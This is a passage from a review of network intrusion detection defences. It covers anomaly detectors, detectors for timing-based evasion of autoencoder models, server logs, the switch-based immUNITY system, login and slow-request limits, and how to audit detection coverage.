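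Ordinary traffic can also become unfamiliar to the system. After training on UNSW-NB15, the system flagged 73% of the packets in CICIDS2017 at the 5% threshold. Flagging so many packets was justified, since the transformer's labels were right only 40% of the time on that dataset. But a team that moved the system to a new network would have far too many flags to investigate until it retrained the models.

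The results are somewhat optimistic because they use the inner layer that worked best for each attack, which an operator could not know in advance. The transformer was also slow, taking 2.4 milliseconds per packet, or about 400 packets per second if it processed them one at a time. The normalizing flow added only about 0.04 milliseconds. Matejek and colleagues suggest reserving the full system for important servers and using a faster neural network elsewhere.

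The system does not read the TCP window size, so an attack that was unusual only in its window size would still look familiar. The researchers also did not test the system against an attacker who knew about it.

### Looking for signs of tampering

Defenders can also look for traces of the evasion itself. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* describes two timing-based detectors that target a published evasion method. That method arranges 235 packets as an image, one row per packet, and calculates timing changes that make an autoencoder accept an attack as normal.

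The first detector measures how much of the autoencoder's reconstruction error comes from the timing columns of the image:

- timing share = error in the timing columns / total error

A high share suggests that someone has altered the timing. The second detector uses a small, separate autoencoder trained only on the timing of unaltered traffic.

The first detector flagged 38,947 of 39,058 altered sequences and only two of 39,058 unaltered ones. The second flagged 1,323 of 1,342 altered sequences and one of 1,342 unaltered ones. The first detector did much worse on one smart light bulb, where it flagged only 28% of the altered port scans and 24% of the altered attempts to identify the device's services.

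The evasion method may not work on a real network. When the researchers saved the altered traffic as packets and read it back, rounding the packet times undid much of the change, and the autoencoder again rated the traffic almost as suspicious as the original attack. They tested the first detector on altered numbers taken directly from memory, which an attacker could not send over a network, and the second on the saved traffic, which had largely lost its ability to evade the autoencoder.

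The detectors monitor only timing, and the researchers tested them against just one evasion method, on one dataset, assuming that the attacker did not know about them. An ordinary attack variant, such as a different password-guessing program that works at a different pace, may not leave the traces they look for, because nobody has edited its timing.

### Normalisers, server logs and consistency checks

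A traffic normaliser sits between the internet and the monitored network and rewrites packets that different machines could interpret differently. The detector and the target then receive the same unambiguous version, which addresses the problem Ptacek and Newsham described in 1998.

Homoliak and colleagues note that a normaliser can slow the network down and that an attacker can overload its memory or processor. They add that operating systems differ in how they interpret the same packets, so one rewriting rule may not suit every machine. One alternative is to profile each machine on the network so that the detector can work out how that machine will interpret the traffic. Homoliak's team suggests that training on altered attacks could replace a normaliser, but they did not compare the two.

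A normaliser would not help with the SSH variant, because it can standardise the packets within a connection but cannot merge six login sessions into one without breaking them.

The login server has information that the flow records lack. An SSH server can log every failed password with the account name and the sender's address. If an attacker makes 3,400 guesses, the log will contain 3,400 failures, whether the guesses took 3,400 connections or fewer than 600. One rule that counts failures therefore covers both variants without training examples. A web server's log can also supply HTTP header values.

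Logs also have gaps, because an organisation receives them only from machines it manages. An intruder who takes over a server may be able to delete its logs, so the server should send copies elsewhere. Defenders also have to keep the count both by address and by account, because some attacks come from many addresses and others try many accounts.

A team can also find missed attacks with little effort by comparing records from different systems. If a server logs hundreds of failed logins and the detector raises no alert, either the detector missed the attack or the traffic never reached its sensor.

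Defenders can also check whether different layers of the same connection agree. For example, the browser header may name one operating system while the initial TCP window size suggests another. But harmless traffic can have such mismatches too. A company's proxy server opens its own TCP connection on behalf of a user's browser, so the window size reflects the proxy's operating system while the header names the user's.

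Suppose that one request in 1,000 belongs to an attack, and that 30% of attack requests and 3% of harmless ones have a mismatch. A mismatch then raises the probability that a request belongs to an attack from 0.1% to about 1%. A mismatch may help an analyst decide what to investigate first, but it is too weak a signal to justify an alert. None of the studies discussed here measures how well such checks work in practice.

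### Counting across connections

In *immUNITY* (2026), Wei, Hasegawa and colleagues count each sender's suspicious behaviour in the network rather than on the servers. They consider relying on the servers risky because a misconfigured server may not protect itself. Their system combines a programmable switch, which is fast but has little memory, with a network card that has its own processor and much more memory.

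The switch keeps a list of malicious senders and diverts their traffic to a separate system for closer inspection. It forwards connections that the card has already cleared and sends the card a short summary of the packet headers from all other connections. On the card, a decision-tree model clears connections that look harmless, after their third packet at the earliest. Rules adapted from the network monitor Zeek then count failed connections and other suspicious events among the remaining connections. When a sender's count passes a threshold, the card adds that sender to the switch's list.

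Wei and colleagues tested the system on recorded internet traffic from Japan and the United States. They found no Slowloris attacks or password guessing in the recordings, so they generated some and mixed them in. The system identified every attacking address for Slowloris, SSH guessing and FTP guessing, with a precision of 1.00. However, the published figures are consistent with only ten attacking addresses per attack, and detecting ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

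A comparison with NetBeacon, an earlier system that runs entirely on a switch, shows why counting helps. NetBeacon judges packets and connections individually. It also found every address behind these three attacks, but its precision was between 0.001 and 0.77. When the researchers added their counting rules to it, precision rose to between 0.15 and 0.91, but it then missed some attackers.

The system's 99% recall for scans is less informative because Zeek labelled the scans in the recordings and the system's own rules come from Zeek. The figure mainly measures how closely the faster system reproduces Zeek's labels.

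Wei and colleagues divert suspicious traffic for closer inspection instead of blocking it, because blocking could cut off many innocent users. In one 15-minute recording, the busiest address produced 35,697 harmless connections and 58 that Zeek classed as scans, perhaps because many people shared it. But the system also diverts some harmless traffic by mistake, and closer inspection can delay it. In the same recording, mistakenly diverted packets from harmless addresses made up 3.3% of all traffic.

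The model can also create a blind spot, because once it clears a connection, the counting rules no longer receive that connection's traffic. In a test on port scans from CICIDS2017, suspicious packets that the system forwarded without inspection made up about 1% of all traffic. The researchers blame errors by the model and think training it on that traffic could help.

### Limits on the server

A limit on login attempts can slow a password-guessing attack even when every detector misses it. The limit has to count failures across connections, because a program could otherwise reset the count by opening a new connection.

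A server can limit how many wrong passwords it accepts for each account. If the limit is five an hour, an attacker can try 120 passwords a day on one account, so a list of 3,400 takes about 28 days. The limit works equally well against both SSH variants because it counts guesses rather than connections. It would not protect an account whose password was near the top of the list. It also lets an attacker lock out the account's owner by deliberately guessing wrong, so a growing delay may be better than a complete lockout. Replacing passwords with cryptographic keys avoids the problem because there is no password to guess.

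A server can defend against slow denial-of-service attacks by enforcing request deadlines and minimum data rates. Lukaseder, Maile and colleagues (2018) warn in *SDN-Assisted Network-Based Mitigation of Slow DDoS Attacks* that deadlines can also cut off legitimate users with slow connections.

Some limits cut off more legitimate users than others. Uploading a 6-megabyte photo at 50 kilobytes per second takes two minutes. A one-minute deadline would end that upload, but a minimum rate of 10 kilobytes per second would not. Either limit would end a request that trickles in at a few bytes per second.

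Neither limit prevents an attacker from reconnecting. If a server has room for C connections and closes each slow one after T seconds, an attacker who wants to keep it full has to open new ones at a rate of

- C / T connections per second

If a server can hold 300 connections and gives each request 20 seconds to arrive, an attacker must open 15 connections per second to keep it full. This takes more effort than opening 300 connections once, but an attacker may still manage it easily. In Catillo and colleagues' test, request deadlines did little to keep the server available during a Slowloris attack. Limiting simultaneous connections from each address makes the attack harder, but it also restricts users who share an address.

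These limits also depend on an administrator who knows to set them. Lukaseder and colleagues therefore designed a defence that runs in the network and needs no changes to the server. It regularly checks whether the server still responds. If the server stops responding, the network's switches copy its incoming traffic to a monitor, which looks for clients that send few packets at very even intervals. For three consecutive packets that arrive at times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the unevenness is

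- Δ = |(t₃ − t₂) − (t₂ − t₁)|

A program that sends packets at exactly equal intervals has a Δ of 0, whereas a person on a poor connection usually sends them irregularly. The system blocks the clients it identifies and closes their connections, so the server can recover without waiting for those connections to time out.

The researchers found that packet rate and evenness together reliably identified attackers after a period of training on the network being protected. However, the defence starts only after the server has become unreachable, and it might block a harmless device that reports at regular intervals.

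### Auditing coverage

A team can find gaps in advance by listing what its detector measures and what it leaves out. The list should come from the feature extractor's actual output or source code, because Engelen and colleagues found that CICFlowMeter did not build its records as users expected. For each missing property, the team can check whether another system records it.

| Missing from a typical flow record | Where to find it | What may still be missing |
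|---|---|---|
| Number of failed logins | Login server's log | Servers that do not send their logs |
| HTTP header values | Web server's log | Headers that the server does not log |
| Changes in the TCP window during a connection | Packet sensor that follows each connection | Traffic that bypasses the sensor |
| Earlier connections from the same sender | Counts across flow records | Attacks spread over many addresses |
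| Whether the server still responds | Regular test requests | The cause of the failure |

A log closes a gap only if somebody acts on it, and a web server may record every header for years without anyone examining them. The team should therefore also note which rule checks each log, who receives its alerts, and how long the alerts take to arrive.

The next step is to run attacks, with permission, in an isolated network, using spare machines or a tool such as ConCap. Verkerken and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the imagined attacker may do, then testing several variants of each attack. They also advise studying an attack program's settings first, since some don't affect the traffic and need no separate test.

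The team should include the original attack in its tests as a control. If it plans to retrain the detector, it should keep some variants out of the training data and test on those. For each run, the team should record whether the attack achieved its goal, whether the detector flagged it, and whether any other system raised an alert. A missed detection matters less if the login server's log triggered an alert within a minute.

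A few successful runs prove little. If a detector catches a variant in all n independent runs, its true miss rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

- 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 26% after ten runs, 9.5% after 30 and 4.9% after 60. Thousands of flow records from one run cannot replace repeated runs, because anything unusual about that run affects all of its records.

The team should repeat the tests when it retrains the model, updates the feature extractor or changes a server's settings. A server setting alone can hide an attack, as the request filter did with Hulk in the Sannio experiments.
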